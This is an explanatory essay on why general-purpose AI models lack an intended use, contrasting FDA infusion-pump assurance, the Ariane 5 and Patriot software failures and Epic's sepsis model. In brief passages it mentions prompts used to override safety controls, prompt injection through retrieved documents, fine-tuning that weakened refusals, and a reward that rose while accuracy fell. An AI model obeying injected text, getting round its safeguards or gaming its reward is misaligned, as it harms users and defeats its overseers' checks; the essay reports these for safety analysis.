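# Why AI systems are not tied to the uses they were designed for, and what this means for release, risk assessment and safety assurance

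## What ties traditional software to the use it was built for?

A general-purpose AI model can perform many distinct tasks and was not built for any one in particular. The best-known examples are the large language models behind chatbots. The organisation that trains such a model, its developer, usually releases it before anyone has decided what it will be used for. Another organisation, such as a hospital or a bank, may then become a deployer by using the model for its own purpose. Many more people use chatbots directly for whatever they need.

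Makers of safety-critical software, the kind whose failure can injure or kill, traditionally begin by stating its intended use ("intended purpose" in EU law). This statement covers the purpose, users and conditions for which they design the product and for which a regulator approves it. Nearly everything they do afterwards to make the product safe refers back to it. Engineers call this work assurance, which means producing justified confidence that a system meets its safety requirements. How much of this work is still possible without a stated use depends on what engineers need the statement for, which a small medical device illustrates well.

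### One pump, from stated use to approval

A syringe pump slowly pushes a drug from a syringe into a patient. In Baxter Healthcare's Novum IQ pump, a motor turns a screw that presses on the plunger, and software controls the speed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received Baxter's application in April 2021 and cleared the pump on 30 August 2022.

Baxter's public summary of its evidence, reproduced in Innolitics' *K211125 · Baxter Healthcare Corporation*, begins with the pump's intended use. The pump is for the controlled delivery of drugs, nutrition and blood products into a vein, an artery, the gut or the tissue under the skin. The patients are adults, children and newborns in hospitals and outpatient clinics, and the users are trained health professionals. Each part of this description adds to or reduces the work Baxter had to do. If Baxter had included home use, it would have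 had to explain how people without clinical training would cope with the pump, as the FDA asks in its 2014 guidance *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*. It would also have had to design for stronger electromagnetic interference, which in homes can exceed the default test levels for hospitals. The guidance is not binding, but Baxter followed it.

The next steps are fairly standard across industries. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides traditional safety engineering into eight steps. Engineers first describe the product's environment. For an autopilot, this is the aircraft, the weather, the sensors and the ways sensors fail. For an infusion pump, it is the ward, the tubing, the nurse and the patient, all of which the FDA counts as parts of the "infusion pump system". Engineers then write requirements, which state what effect the product must have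 on that environment.

For the pump, the main requirement is to deliver fluid at the rate the nurse sets. Suppose a doctor orders 5 micrograms of a drug per kilogram per minute for a newborn of 3 kilograms, and the syringe holds 1,000 micrograms per millilitre. The pump must then run at

rate = (dose × weight × 60) ÷ concentration = (5 × 3 × 60) ÷ 1,000 = 0.9 millilitres per hour.

Now suppose the syringe holds 2,000 micrograms per millilitre but the nurse has entered 1,000. The motor runs at exactly 0.9 millilitres per hour and every component works as designed, but the baby receives twice the intended dose.

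*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives a syringe pump's wrong dose rate as an example of a hazard, a condition that can lead to harm. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so one hazard can carry many risks. A doubled dose of one drug may have little effect on a healthy adult, while a doubled dose of another may kill a premature baby. Nobody can estimate the probability or the severity without knowing who the patients are and what is in the syringe.

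In the next step, hazard analysis, engineers search for such conditions and their causes. The FDA gives makers a starting list, which ranges from kinked tubes and memory leaks to nurses who see so many warnings that they stop reading them. It also expects makers to consider "predictable misuse". Engineers then write safety requirements, which are constraints that remove a hazard or make it rarer or less severe. For the error above, a requirement might have the pump take the concentration from the hospital's own drug list and make the nurse confirm it against the label on the syringe. This might work better than a cap on the dose, which would not catch the error because the pump calculates the dose from the wrong concentration. Bloomfield and Rushby treat checking that the safety requirements deal with the hazards as a separate step, and they think this step fails most often. They attribute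 all failures of modern aircraft to it, and none to software that departed from its specification.

Design comes next, followed by verification and validation. In verification, engineers check whether the product meets its specification. Baxter reviewed the code, analysed it automatically without running it, and tested the parts separately and together. In validation, engineers check whether the product suits its intended use. Baxter did this by observing representative users working with the pump in a simulated clinic.

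Even verification, which compares a product with its specification, depends on the stated use, because that use determines what the specification should require. Baxter specifies that with most compatible syringes the flow stays within 5% of the set rate under most conditions. Whether 5% is good enough depends on the drug, so the FDA asks makers to justify their accuracy figures by the indications for use, including the therapeutic range of any fluids they name.

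All of this goes into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. It consists of a top claim, the evidence for it, and the reasoning that connects them. Baxter's top claim was that the design is adequately safe for its intended use. The FDA advises makers to trace every hazardous situation to at least one control, and to show that they have verified and validated every control in the finished device.

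The approval itself depended on the stated use. Baxter did not test the Novum on patients. It relied on a legal route that lets a maker show that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, in this case a rival's syringe pump that the FDA had cleared in 2011. Baxter compared the two line by line, beginning with what each was for. It listed fewer routes into the body, leaving out two routes into the spine that were listed for the older pump. In its clearance letter, the FDA found the devices equivalent "for the indications for use stated in the enclosure". Evidence about one pump could support the approval of another, with a different maker and different software, because the use stayed the same.

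The tie to intended use continues after approval. The FDA expects most changes to a pump to need a new submission, and it warns that a device may no longer be equivalent to an already marketed one if its intended use changes. In a clearance letter for another Baxter pump, the FDA (2025) reviewed software and labelling changes that followed two recalls, and again limited its finding of equivalence to the stated indications.

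### The edge of the stated use

An operational design domain is a written description of the conditions under which a system is designed to work properly. The term comes from automated driving, where it covers conditions such as road layout, speed limits and weather. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes using it for AI in general. The Novum has such a description, though it isn't called an operational design domain: 10 to 40 degrees Celsius, air pressure from 70 to 102 kilopascals, syringes of 1 to 60 millilitres, and a minimum recommended flow rate. The context of use is the task, users, surroundings and consequences of one deployment, such as a particular neonatal ward on a particular night. It may fall inside or outside the operational design domain.

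In August 2025 Baxter warned customers about a software fault in an infusion pump that occurred when the pump ran below its minimum recommended rate. According to FDA's *Infusion Pumps Correction*, the fault could make the pump report a motor error that had not happened and stop the infusion. It occurred only with syringes of 10 millilitres or more and after particular changes of rate. With one 10-millilitre syringe, a nurse triggered it by changing the rate from 0.07 to 0.06 millilitres per hour. The software accepted these rates although Baxter did not recommend them, so the limit it enforced was looser than the written one.

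The same notice described a second fault, which could occur without any such departure. If a nurse tried to silence a blockage alarm just as the pump was restarting by itself, the screen could go blank, and the nurse could no longer adjust the treatment. Baxter had received three reports of serious injury and none of death for the two faults combined, counting both this pump and a larger sister model.

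The traditional process therefore does not guarantee safety. FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* counts 87 recalls of infusion pumps from 2005 through 2009, and the agency traced many of the problems to design faults that makers could have corrected earlier. The clean record that Bloomfield and Rushby report for verification is for aircraft, whose makers pay for much slower and more expensive checking. The stated use does give everyone a way to say what went wrong. Baxter could tell hospitals which rates to avoid with which syringe because it had a description of proper use to compare the fault with.

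### A nurse asks a language model for a dose

Suppose that the nurse caring for the same newborn on the same ward is unsure of the conversion and asks a chatbot for the rate. The arithmetic is easy for a current language model, so the nurse will very likely get 0.9 millilitres per hour. The difficulty is in establishing what grounds the nurse has for relying on that answer.

Some pumps have built-in dose calculators. The FDA asks their makers to write out the algorithm in symbols, define every parameter and say which ones the user can change, justify from clinical data or the literature why the algorithm suits the intended patients, and verify and validate the calculator to show that its results are correct. The first two items would take only a few lines for the formula above.

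The developer of a language model cannot supply these. Its nearest equivalent to an algorithm is an enormous set of numbers that training produced, and the model uses the same numbers to draft wedding speeches. There is no fixed list of parameters either, because the nurse may give the weight in pounds, forget the concentration, or use a brand name that means another drug in another country. There are also no intended patients. Someone could still test the model by asking it ten thousand dosing questions and counting the errors, and the result would be real evidence about those questions, in that wording, for that version of the model. But that evidence may not last, according to Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, because the behaviour of AI systems varies with the prompt, and the company behind a model may update it outside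 the control of those who built a product on it.

It is unfair to fault the model for this, since nobody offered it as a dose calculator, but that is also the problem. Safety is a property of a system in its surroundings, and a model alone is not a system. An AI system also includes the interface, instructions, tools and data through which people use the model. Suppose the hospital builds a dosing assistant on the same model, restricts it to the hospital's own drug list, uses an ordinary calculator for the arithmetic and displays the formula. The model has not changed, but a deployer can now state an intended use, look for hazards and test the assistant with nurses. Bloomfield and Rushby assign these tasks to whoever builds the application, but nobody has built a dosing application for the nurse who uses the chatbot.

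McDermid and colleagues call safety work on the model itself "upstream" and safety work on a system in its context of use "downstream". They illustrate the need for downstream work with a humanoid robot. In a care home, the robot moves among frail people, and its makers must limit the force of its touch. In a factory, the people at risk are probably maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a reliable way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they come near. Inspecting the robot alone would not show which control matters. Aviation regulators act on the same view. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the US authority certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft.

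### Three claims

Generality is not new in infusion pumps. Baxter describes the Novum as a "general purpose" pump, and its drug library has room for 5,000 drugs. FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Safety Research* describes a project on a "generic" pump, a set of reference models and specifications that any manufacturer could adapt. The public hazard analysis for the generic pump, *Generic Infusion Pump Hazard Analysis and Safety Requirements Version 1.0* (2009), was part of work that started with requirements and hazards and used them to plan its tests. The drug varies in the first case and the manufacturer in the second, but the use is still to deliver fluid to a patient at a controlled rate.

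When people say that general-purpose AI is different because it has no intended use, they may mean any of three things:

1. Nobody derives the model's design from a use.
2. People choose the use after release, and often they are not the people who built the model.
3. Evidence that someone gathers for one use does not carry over to another.

These three claims can be true separately. If a company trained a model with no use in mind and then sold it for a single purpose, the first claim would be true but not the second. The second has precedents in ordinary software, which programmers have long reused in products its developers never imagined. The third is true even of pumps, as the extra requirements for home use show.

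The third claim also needs a qualification. Evidence sometimes does carry over, but only when someone can give a reason why it should. The FDA lets a pump maker test representative configurations, provided that the maker explains why the results also apply to the untested ones. For a pump the explanation is physical, since tube length, syringe size and flow rate affect accuracy in known ways. Good results at the lowest, middle and highest rates are therefore a reason to expect good results in between. A dosing question and a request to summarise a discharge letter do not lie on a scale like this, and for a general-purpose model it is often unclear why evidence from one use would apply to another.

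The third claim applies in full to narrow AI, meaning a model that its makers train and measure for one task fixed in advance, such as spotting pedestrians in camera images. McDermid and colleagues ask whether a self-driving car that copes with French roads would cope with German ones, and whether one from the United States would cope in Britain. They expect the answer to depend on details such as the size and meaning of road signs. Narrow models can thus show an evaluation gap, a difference between how a model performs in tests before release and in real use. The second claim mostly does not apply, since a pedestrian detector is of little use for anything else.

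The first claim is partly true of narrow AI, as Bloomfield and Rushby's eight steps show. They argue that specification and verification are hard for every learned system because engineers do not know in enough detail how it works. General-purpose models also make the five earlier steps hard, from describing the environment to checking the safety requirements, because the developer does not know where the model will be used. The makers of a pedestrian detector cannot derive its inner workings from its use either, but they know about the street and choose the training pictures and the measure of success with it in mind.

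## How does an AI model come to be built without a particular use?

The makers of a language model start from a very large collection of text, unlike the makers of an infusion pump, who start from the patient and the drug. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) contrasts language models with older software, for which programmers built different techniques for different abilities. Pachocki describes most of today's techniques as ways of harnessing one simpler process, training a predictor on a huge body of data.

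Most leading developers disclose little about how they build their models. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. With *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), it released the data, code and intermediate versions of a family of language models, so anyone can follow one of them from raw text to finished assistant.

### Learning to predict text

The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside its network. In the first stage, pretraining, its developers ran 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, computer code and other text through it. A token is a word or a piece of a word. At each position in the text, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The training program looks up the probability of the token that did come next, and adjusts the parameters slightly so that this probability would have been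 higher. The program is trying to lower a quantity called the loss:

loss(θ) = −(1/T) × Σ log q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ), summed over t = 1 to T.

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the T tokens of the text, θ stands for the parameters, and q is the probability that the model gave to the correct token after receiving the earlier ones. *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) writes the same goal as an average to maximise, and notes that this is equivalent to minimising cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly a set of probabilities fits the data. With natural logarithms, a correct token adds 0.11 to the sum if its probability was 0.9, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and 2.30 if it was 0.1.

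OpenAI measures this loss on some of its own code, which it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and the company's models began to solve open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from about 37% to about 47%. This seems a small change for such a large gain in ability. Pretraining also still seems to have a lot of room to improve. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

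The loss formula contains text and parameters, but no term for the user, the task, the setting or the harm a mistake would do. Suppose one training text is a worked dosing calculation for the newborn on the syringe pump, ending in 0.9 millilitres per hour. If the model gives the correct digit a probability of 0.1, the loss rises by the same amount as if it had given that probability to the correct adjective in a film review. Baxter, by contrast, had to set the accuracy of its pump according to what an error would do to a patient.

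The usual explanation of why training a model to predict text gives it useful abilities is that much text is hard to predict without them. A model that can do arithmetic will predict the last line of a worked calculation better than one that can't, so training favours parameters that do arithmetic, even if no developer set it as a goal.

Developers do have goals at this stage, though, and pursue them by choosing the training text. As a baseline for their own method, Hatamizadeh and colleagues took a small pretrained model and gave it ordinary next-token training on about a billion more tokens from academic papers, mathematics textbooks and web pages. Its average score on mathematics tests rose from 24% to 31%, while its score on a broad set of exam questions fell from 50% to 42%. The training objective stayed the same, so the change came from the choice of text.

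Ettinger and colleagues made such choices on a larger scale. After training the 32-billion-parameter model on general text, they trained it on 100 billion tokens selected to improve its mathematics, code and answers to general-knowledge questions, and then on another 100 billion that included many long documents. They also mixed in examples of instructions and step-by-step reasoning to prepare the model for later training. Their stated targets are reasoning over long texts, calling other programs, coding, following instructions, general chat and recalling knowledge. This list is the closest thing Olmo 3 has to a statement of intended use, but it covers only kinds of task and leaves out the users and the conditions of use.

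### From predictor to assistant

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, since text on the web sometimes continues that way. Developers therefore train it further. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical book on this later training, distinguishes three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers, which mainly teaches it the form of a good answer. In preference tuning, developers train it towards the answers people prefer, often using a second model that has learned those preferences. The third method is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, for instance by running a unit test on code the model wrote.

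*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) gives the general goal of reinforcement learning as maximising the average reward. In slightly different notation:

J(θ) = E[r(o)], with o drawn from π(· | u; θ) and u drawn from D.

D is a collection of questions, u is one of them, π is the model, o is the model's answer, and r(o) is the reward for that answer. When the reward is based on human preferences, a second network calculates it. Developers train that network beforehand on pairs of answers that people have compared. For tasks with checkable answers, a simple rule compares the model's answer with a reference.

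Developers' aims enter this formula directly, because developers choose the questions and the reward. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, mentions solving science problems, writing code and being a helpful, honest and harmless assistant among the things that reinforcement learning teaches. Developers therefore do design general-purpose models for some uses, but these uses are very broad. A reward for code that passes its tests is the same whether the code will run a game or an infusion pump.

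The reward may also fail to measure what the developer wanted. Verma describes a training run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while the model's accuracy fell.

Later training takes less computing than pretraining, at least for Olmo 3. The first 32-billion-parameter assistant took roughly 56 days to make, 47 for the base model and nine for everything afterwards. Ettinger and colleagues estimate the total cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 an hour for each processor. They used the same base model to make one version that reasons at length before it answers and another that answers briefly and calls other programs. They also used the smaller base model to make experimental versions that went straight to reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, following precise instructions or a mixture of these.

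Such differences in later training can matter a great deal. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have nearly the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, yet The Rupture Brief gives their scores on Anthropic's internal index of ability as 127 and 142.5. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among those with equal pretraining loss, ability grew 52% as fast as at the frontier of such models, with a range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models. If it does, roughly half of recent progress came from outside pretraining, where developers have more say over what the model becomes good at.

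### Finding out what the model can do

Unlike Baxter with its pump, developers of general-purpose models normally have to run tests to discover what their models can do. Lee and colleagues count this among the main reasons why traditional safety cases do not fit such models.

Kaplan notes that pretraining loss helps to forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining. But the loss is an average over all kinds of text, and any one ability affects only a small part of it. Ettinger and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared mixtures of training text on small models to save compute. Small models often do no better than chance at mathematics, code or multiple-choice questions, so their scores are little help in choosing a mixture for a large model. The team instead measured how much probability a small model gave to the correct written answer, which improves well before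 the model starts to get answers right.

Researchers disagree about whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow. Some of the surprise comes from the scoring, because steady improvement can look like a jump when a test gives credit only for a fully correct answer. Scoring that gives partial credit can show the steady improvement, but only on tasks that someone has already thought of and has the right answers for, so it gives no warning of an ability that nobody thought to test.

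The same team also set aside four tests until after release so that they could not tune the model to them. The 32-billion-parameter base model scored 22% on one of these, a set of harder programming exercises, and 66% on a better-known programming test that the team had used during development. Both tests involve writing short programs, yet a software company could not have known what to expect from either score alone.

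A low score does not prove that an ability is missing either. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that results depend heavily on the examples and on the wording of the prompt. It is therefore hard to show with confidence that a system cannot do something, because someone may later find a prompt that works.

### Adding a use afterwards

The loss formula also explains why a new application can cost so little. The model's probabilities for the next token depend on all the tokens before it, and a written instruction adds tokens at the start. A hospital can therefore change the model's answers by putting a paragraph about drug doses and nurses before every question, without changing the parameters. The hospital pays someone to write the paragraph, plus a small charge for computing. The developer has already paid to build the model, which Bengio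 and colleagues estimate costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system. Before general-purpose models, the hospital would probably have had to collect thousands of labelled examples and train its own model. The price of a prompt does not, however, include any of the hazard analysis or testing that Baxter had to do.

Small changes in a prompt can have large effects. Ettinger and colleagues cite research in which correcting the template around a question improved scores more than reinforcement learning did. Bengio and colleagues report that irrelevant information in a mathematics problem can make models considerably less accurate. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, note that people have also used prompts to override safety controls in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

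A deployer can also supply documents. In retrieval, a program searches a collection for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. The results for Olmo 3 suggest why this is useful. The latest 32-billion-parameter reasoning version solved 96% of the problems in a well-known mathematics test but answered only 31% of the questions in a test of short facts, many of them about obscure people and things. With retrieval, the hospital's assistant can take a drug's concentration from the hospital's current list instead of relying on what the model learned in training. But a mistake in the list is then likely to reappear in the answer, and the model may treat text in a document as an instruction, which engineers call prompt injection. Lee and colleagues give prompt injection as an example of behaviour that appears only in tests that resemble deployment.

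Developers can also give a model tools. The model writes a request, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back into the prompt. A calculator lets the model do exact arithmetic, and a web browser lets it read today's news. Developers build agents by adding software, often called scaffolding, that repeats this cycle and keeps track of a goal. Manus, one such agent, searches the web, writes software and makes purchases. An agent may place an order based on a wrong number, whereas a wrong number in a chat does harm only if a person acts on it.

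A 2023 study by Davidson and others, summarised by Williams and colleagues, measured how much such additions help. On benchmarks, most of the methods improved a model more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and many improved it more than a twentyfold increase would have. The figures for current models may differ, but a developer who tests a model on its own may still learn rather little about what it can do with good software around it.

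Unlike all of these, fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, but it typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training, according to Williams and colleagues. Bengio and colleagues describe researchers who produced highly capable models by fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 examples written by a stronger model.

The effects can be uneven. Hatamizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter model on worked reasoning and then applied reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Its score rose from 54% to 74% on broad exam questions and from 72% to 94% on school-level word problems. It fell from 71% to 62% on a small set of competition problems, although the reinforcement learning was meant to improve mathematics.

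Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data made a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. The study is a few years old, and developers have since tried to strengthen their safeguards. But a hospital that fine-tuned its assistant on discharge letters might still remove a protection the developer had tested, without either noticing.

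### Narrow models come loose too

A narrow model's training objective doesn't fully determine what the model learns, although some engineers regard building such a model as safety work in itself. Suppose that in almost all the training pictures for a pedestrian detector, people are standing upright on a pavement. The detector could rely on the shape of the body, the pavement, or both, and do equally well on more pictures from the same streets, so the difference may matter only when somebody is lying in the road. Which of these it relies on depends partly on chance, because training starts from random parameters and uses the pictures in random order.

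*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) defines underspecification as the case where one training process can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image classifier repeatedly, changing only the random starting point. The copies scored almost the same on the standard test, but their scores varied more when the pictures were pixelated or had altered contrast. Models for detecting eye disease diverged in the same way on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. A developer therefore could not use the standard test to decide which model to choose.

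A year later, *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) reported a more encouraging result. Across many image models, those that did better on the usual test also tended to do better under new conditions, and the relationship was often nearly linear. The pattern was weaker in some cases, including slides of tissue from different hospitals. This result is compatible with that of D'Amour and colleagues, because they compared models with equal scores, while Miller and colleagues compared weak models with strong ones. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests that match the needs of the application. This is sensible advice for a pedestrian detector, but following it requires knowing the application.

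Distribution shift is a change between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. The best-known medical example is a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large American supplier of health-record software, developed the model using records from three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reports an independent test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

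Wong and colleagues mainly measured the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At the alert level they examined, the model raised an alarm in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis. About one alarm in eight was correct. Of the patients it caught, 183 had not received antibiotics in time, so for most of the others the alarm added little to what clinicians had already seen.

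Different patients were probably only part of the reason. Epic had also defined sepsis differently, partly through billing codes, so the model was trained to predict something somewhat different from what Wong and colleagues measured. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, and the model's performance dropped to about the level of chance. Much of its apparent ability to predict sepsis seems to have come from what doctors and nurses were already doing.

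Lyons and colleagues (2023) found that the model's accuracy also varied considerably among nine hospitals in a single network, so a good result at one would have been weak evidence that the model would work well at another. Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records before using it.

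## Did ordinary software not have the same problem?

Long before language models existed, engineers were using software in ways its developers had not planned. Two of the best-known software failures happened this way, and official inquiries documented both in detail.

### A new rocket with an old rocket's software

On 4 June 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded on its first flight, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. Two identical inertial reference units, one active and one backup, measured the rocket's orientation and movement. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), these units were practically the same as those on the older Ariane 4, particularly in their software.

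Part of the software aligned the sensors before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. This let the crew restart a countdown that had stopped in its last few seconds without repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. Launch crews had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and didn't need the feature. The board presumed that the engineers kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

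The alignment program calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number stayed safely below this limit. But Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, and after about 37 seconds the number was too large. The conversion failed in the backup unit, and a twentieth of a second later in the active one. Both processors then shut down, as their specification required after any such error. The active unit sent diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket broke apart.

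The engineers had identified seven variables for which such a conversion could fail, and had protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%, reasoning that these variables were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true of the speed variable on Ariane 4 but not on Ariane 5. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, so the supplier never tested the units against it. The board found that a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault. The project had planned to include the real units in its simulations of the whole flight, but dropped this in 1992, partly because it considered the units already fully qualified.

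### A hundred hours at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an American Patriot air defence battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, explains that engineers had designed the Patriot for use in Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 2,400 kilometres per hour. They expected each battery to operate for only a few hours in one place, to avoid detection. In the Gulf, the army generally kept the batteries at fixed sites and used them against missiles flying at about 6,000 kilometres per hour. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours without a restart.

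The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, as one third has in decimal, and the computer cut it off to fit a 24-bit register. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out in 1992 that the stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰). Calculated time therefore fell behind by about one part in a million:

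clock error = running time × 2⁻²⁰.

After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, this comes to 0.343 seconds. Once the radar had detected a missile, the software predicted where it would appear next and processed only signals from that area, called the range gate. GAO calculated how far the clock error would shift the gate:

| Running time (hours) | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
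|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Beyond about 20 hours, the target was outside the gate.

Skeel found that an incomplete attempt to adapt the Patriot's software to ballistic missiles had turned a harmless error into a serious one. To predict a missile's path, the software needs only the time between two radar pulses. If both times are short by nearly the same amount, the error almost disappears when the software subtracts one from the other. Programmers had written a more accurate conversion of clock time, but they had not inserted it in all of the half a dozen or so places that needed it, so the program was now subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one. Skeel also mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, so a correct clock might not have saved the barracks.

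The army had some warning. Israeli commanders used data recorders, which American commanders avoided because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Two weeks before the attack, Israeli data showed that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The system would lose its target at 50%, which it would reach after 20 hours if the shift grew at a steady rate. Army officials did not do this calculation because they assumed that nobody ran a battery for that long. On 21 February they told users that "very long run times" could cause a shift, but didn't give a number. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

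In both cases the software depended on a fact about its original use, the rocket's speed or the battery's running time, and nobody checked whether that fact was still true. But each limit was definite, and investigators could state it once they looked. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board therefore recommended that the project identify every implicit assumption in the code about the values it would receive, and check each one against the restrictions on the equipment's use.

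### Parts made for no particular product

Manufacturers of safety-critical products have long bought parts from suppliers who did not know which products the parts would go into. For example, a medical pump may run on an operating system that is also used in office computers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls this off-the-shelf software, meaning a generally available component whose development the device maker does not fully control. FDA's *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023), first issued in 1999, says that the device maker gives up this control but remains responsible for the device's safety.

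The FDA asks the device maker to state which version of the supplier's software it uses, why that software suits the device, and what design limitations and known faults it has. The maker should test that version in the device. If the version changes, the maker should test the whole system again, because the new version may contain program paths that the maker cannot see. The maker should also prevent users from running other software on the device, such as word processors and games. Where a failure could kill or seriously injure someone, the FDA also wants assurance about how the supplier developed the software. If the maker cannot get that assurance and the remaining risk is unacceptable, the software may be unsuitable for that device.

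IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, has a similar category called software of unknown provenance. It covers general software not developed for a medical device and older software without adequate development records. Manufacturers only need to specify and test such a component for the functions their device relies on, such as access to the hard disk or running several processes at once. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, notes that some feel obliged to specify and test the whole component, which is unlikely to succeed with an operating system. The institute also includes software that a manufacturer wrote for a different purpose, which is rather similar to the case of the inertial software on Ariane 5.

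The car industry goes further and lets suppliers design parts for reuse from the start. ISO 26262, its main standard for the safety of electronics and software, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier does not know which car the part will go into, so it writes down its assumptions about the car. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) lists assumptions about use, such as timing limits and the safety mechanisms that the rest of the car will provide, and about the environment, such as electrical characteristics. The supplier derives safety requirements from the assumed hazards and shows that the part meets them under the assumed conditions. It then writes a safety manual explaining how the carmaker must install, configure and test the part. The integrator, the company that builds the part into a larger system, has to compare the assumptions with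 the real design. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, part of the chip maker's safety documentation, requires the integrator to verify and fulfil every assumption.

A list like this might well have saved Ariane 5. It would have included a limit on horizontal speed during the first 40 seconds of flight, and someone would have had to compare that limit with the new trajectory. For the same reason, the board wanted suppliers of all mission-critical devices to declare such limits.

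The method is hard to apply even to simple parts. McDermid and colleagues describe a flat electric motor for cars, a project on which one of them advised. The motor only turns a shaft, and the number of possible layouts is small. A carmaker might fit one motor to each wheel, one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, one to the rear axle alone, or one to each rear wheel. The same fault can have different effects in these layouts. If the only motor, on the rear axle, cuts out, the car loses power. If one of two rear-wheel motors cuts out while the other keeps pushing, the car may also pull to one side. A supplier who doesn't know the layout has to analyse all of them, which McDermid and colleagues found more complex than analysing one actual design.

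### Trying the same methods on a language model

Suppose the hospital from the earlier example treats the language model in its dosing assistant as software of unknown provenance. Some of the difficulties will be familiar. *Participatory Assessment of Large Language Model Applications in an Academic Medical Center* (2025) points out that the rules for medical devices cover a device's entire development, and that the developers of general-purpose models most likely did not follow them. This is a serious obstacle, but device makers already face it with other software, and the standard has a category for software of unknown provenance partly because development records are often missing.

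Even users who cannot program could already choose what to use ordinary software for. A nurse could build a dose calculator in a spreadsheet in ten minutes without the spreadsheet's developer knowing, and probably without anyone analysing the hazards. But the nurse has to write a formula, which a pharmacist can open and compare with the correct one. A chatbot differs in degree, but the difference is very large, because the nurse only has to ask and can ask for almost anything that people do with text.

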